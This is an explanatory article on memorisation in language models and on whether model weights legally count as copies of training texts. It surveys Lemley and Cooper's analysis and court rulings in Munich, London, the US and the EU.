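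Looking facts up in an external store is unproven in large models, and the system often fetches the wrong entry or fails to look a fact up. But *KARLA* (2026) cites theoretical work by Houliston and colleagues in which external lookup outperforms memorisation for models with limited capacity. An external store also keeps the link between a fact and its source, which ordinary training loses.

### What "inherent" can mean

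A system that answers questions about rare cases as accurately as its data allow has to retain details of those cases, either in its weights or in a store. It needs to retain less as it sees more examples of each kind. A system without the details can avoid the invented facts that Kalai and colleagues predict by saying "I don't know", but the question then goes unanswered. In this sense some memorisation is inherent to accurate learning, for people and card indexes as much as for language models.

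The details are mostly facts like the year on a single archive page. None of these theorems implies that a model must be able to recite the page, let alone a whole novel.

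## Whether a model's weights count as a copy of its sources

A model's weights hold some information that lets the model recite a text and some that only helps it predict one. Courts now have to decide whether either kind makes the weights a copy of the text under copyright law.

### Why the status of the weights matters

If a model's weights contain a copy of a protected work, the developer may have infringed copyright by creating the model, even if an output filter prevents users from ever seeing the text. If the weights contain only information the model can use to assemble the text on request, a particular output may infringe, but the model itself probably doesn't.

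Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe what follows under US law if a model's weights count as a copy of its sources. Copying even a small part of a work can infringe copyright, unless the part is trivial or the developer has a defence such as fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Every copy of the model would also be a copy of the work, so developers who publish their weights would face more liability than companies that keep them private. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times has requested this for all GPT models that incorporate its articles.

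### Stored text or statistical patterns

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of the texts it has memorised. A model is far better at producing those texts than others of the same length, and this difference must come from its weights. A video recorder, by contrast, copies any programme equally well. They don't argue that all learning is memorisation or that every such copy infringes copyright.

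The opposing view is that a model is a neutral tool that holds only statistical patterns, and that a user who prompts it for an article creates the copy. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the New York Times's lawsuit by arguing that a toothpick also contains the newspaper's lead article, because someone could measure the toothpick at exactly the right point, convert the length to binary and translate the result into English.

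Cowen's joke is a poor comparison for a model that can reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words, because in the joke the person choosing the measurement supplies the whole article.

Haviv and colleagues, who think memorisation and copyright are separate questions, compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan carries information about what a person is looking at, but a separate program has to turn it into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction needs no such program, because the model that holds the information also generates the text. They accept that nobody can identify which weights store a particular passage. But US law doesn't require a copy to resemble the original, and a film stored as ones and zeros is still a copy.

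### Copies that appear only some of the time

The US Copyright Act doesn't settle whether a model's weights are a copy of its sources. It defines copies as objects in which a work is "fixed", and counts a work as fixed only if the author authorised the fixing. Read literally, this means an unauthorised copy isn't a copy. Courts have ignored the problem, but Lemley and Cooper conclude that the statute's wording can't decide a difficult case.

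Lemley and Cooper look at older technologies, most of which give the same result every time. A JPEG file loses some detail but always opens as the same picture. A model, however, may answer a prompt with a memorised passage once and with something else the next time. The closest precedents involve video games, where courts have found copying even though each player sees a different sequence of images, because the images come from artwork stored in the game. *No Man's Sky*, by contrast, generates planets as players reach them, and Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably hold that the game doesn't already contain planets nobody has visited.

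They apply this reasoning to three groups of works:

| What happens when someone tries to extract the work | Example | Is there a copy in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| It appears reliably after a short prompt | *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
| Large parts appear, but only after hundreds or thousands of attempts | Some partly memorised works | Probably not |
| No significant part appears after thousands of attempts | *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B | No, on current evidence |

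The middle group is the hardest to classify. If one output in 1,000 matches a book, it seems odd to say that the model contained that output when it did not contain the other 999. But Lemley and Cooper also give the opposite argument. The matching output might have a probability of 0.1% while each of the others has a probability of 0.000001%, so the memorised text would be 100,000 times as probable as any alternative. That difference sets it apart from text the model makes up as it goes.

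The difficulty of extraction also depends on how the program chooses its output. A passage that random sampling produces once in 1,000 attempts may appear every time if it is the most probable continuation and the program searches for that. The same weights could therefore pass or fail a test based on how hard extraction is. A court using such a test would have to specify whether it means hard for an ordinary user or for a researcher with full access to the model.

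Lemley and Cooper tentatively predict that US courts will treat a model's weights as a copy of a work only where someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley has represented defendants, including Meta and Anthropic, in several AI copyright cases, but this prediction doesn't clearly favour either side.

They find the result unsatisfying. A new extraction method could show that a model contains a copy when earlier tests had found none, even though its weights had not changed. The result would also penalise developers for publishing their weights, and would cover text that no user ever sees. They would prefer a rule based on what models output. Congress could change the definition of a copy, or courts could extend earlier rulings that the temporary data created in streaming a video is not a copy. Courts could also treat text that is very hard to extract as trivial. However,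 weights last much longer than streaming data, and courts have not yet excused a stored copy for being hard to reach. A rule based only on outputs would also disadvantage authors, who would be unlikely to find out if someone privately extracted their book from a downloaded model.

### Munich and London disagree

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court became the first court to find that a language model contained copies of its sources. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ruled that memorising them was an act of reproduction.

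The court reached this finding by comparing the training data with the models' outputs, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains. It rejected OpenAI's argument that the models store only statistical correlations. It also held OpenAI responsible rather than its users, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and the models' design. Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT* adds that the court found OpenAI at least negligent, because the company had known about the risk of memorisation since at least 2021.

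EU law's exception for text and data mining allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically. Commentators disagree about how far the court applied it. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court applied it to assembling the training data but not to training the model. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* reads the judgment as allowing training so long as it doesn't lead to memorisation. A developer could comply with Open Future's reading by using methods that prevent memorisation, but even those methods might not be enough under Meese's.

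Critics object to both the evidence and the legal reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the court drew much broader conclusions about training from selected screenshots. This objection weakens the general statements about AI models more than the finding on these songs, since a model can't plausibly produce a song's full lyrics by chance. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as a copy. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

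A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator, holding in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. In the passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, the court said that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights.

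Stability AI's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said in 2022 that the company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, too few to store a copy of the average image. But an average doesn't show whether the model has memorised a particular image, and researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion.

Lemley and Cooper point out that the two courts considered different models, types of work and evidence. Under a test based on ease of extraction, both results could be right. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the London court emphasised the form in which the weights hold information, whereas the Munich court asked whether the lyrics could be reproduced from them.

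In 2026 the same Munich chamber applied its reasoning to music in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. The case concerned six compositions. Conventus Law lists memorisation in the model as one of four acts the court prohibited, along with copying for training, offering the model to the public and producing the outputs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court heard research on extraction and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose detail but still contain the work. This directly contradicted the London ruling. The court also applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use. Suno had obtained the songs by getting around YouTube's download restrictions.

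### What US courts have left open

No US court has decided whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it memorised. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* (both 2025), judges in California held that training on the authors' books was fair use. Neither group of authors showed that the model's outputs reproduced substantial parts of their books. The judge in *Kadrey* also stressed that those authors had given little evidence of harm to the market for their work.

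Several plaintiffs have argued that a model is automatically a "derivative work" (an adaptation, such as a translation) of everything in its training data. Courts have mostly rejected this argument, because a derivative work must be substantially similar to the original. Those rulings don't settle the narrower claim that a model's weights contain a particular book.

A court could also find that the weights contain a copy but that making it was fair use. Lemley and Cooper think many of the arguments for allowing training would also apply to that copy, especially if the text never appears in an output. One difference is that companies sell access to the model but not to the training data, and commercial use has counted more heavily against fair use since a 2023 Supreme Court decision. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights a fixed copy, but it cited no court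 decision in support.

The lawsuits against OpenAI in New York could produce the next important US ruling. In 2025 the court allowed claims about ChatGPT's outputs to proceed, and in October 2026 the two sides were arguing over summary judgment, which would decide claims without a trial. OpenAI relies partly on its finding that ChatGPT conversations very rarely reproduce the news plaintiffs' articles word for word. That finding is relevant to how much harm the outputs cause, but it is weak evidence about whether the weights contain the articles, because filters and chat training can stop ChatGPT from showing users text it has memorised.

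### The case before the EU's top court

*Like Company v Google*, brought by a Hungarian company that runs news websites, is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advocates general, gave an opinion on how the court should rule. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who haven't yet decided the case.

Two of the four questions from the Hungarian court concern training. Szpunar considers them hypothetical, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There is no evidence that Google trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" covered by press publishers' rights. He adds that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training on protected works.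 But in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

The other two questions concern articles that Gemini retrieves and places in its context. Szpunar thinks an answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses an article's wording to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original. An answer that only reports the facts doesn't infringe in this way. It also matters whether the system accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. If the judges follow this advice, they will rule on retrieved text and could leave the status of the weights to a later case.

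### Why variation between books is a problem for both sides

Models memorise some books far more than others, so Richard Kadrey and the other authors who sued Meta can't use a model's memorisation of *Harry Potter* as evidence that it memorised their own books. Each author may need separate evidence for each model, which makes it harder to bring a single lawsuit for thousands of authors.

Gathering that evidence takes a lot of computation. Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the Books3 collection. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take over a thousand years of processor time, though many processors could share the work. Authors suing a company that keeps its weights private also have to rely on outputs, unless a court orders the company to give them access.

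Because of the same variation, developers can't argue that models never contain copies. If a model can recite an author's novel, developers can't rebut that author's claim by showing that the model memorises little on average, or by proving that removing any one source would have left the output unchanged. Developers would also struggle to license only the works their models have memorised, because they can't feasibly test everything in the training data.

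Meta models of similar size memorised very different amounts of *Harry Potter*, so a developer would find it hard to argue that memorising nearly the whole book was unavoidable. This supports the Munich court's decision to hold OpenAI responsible for its choice of data and design.
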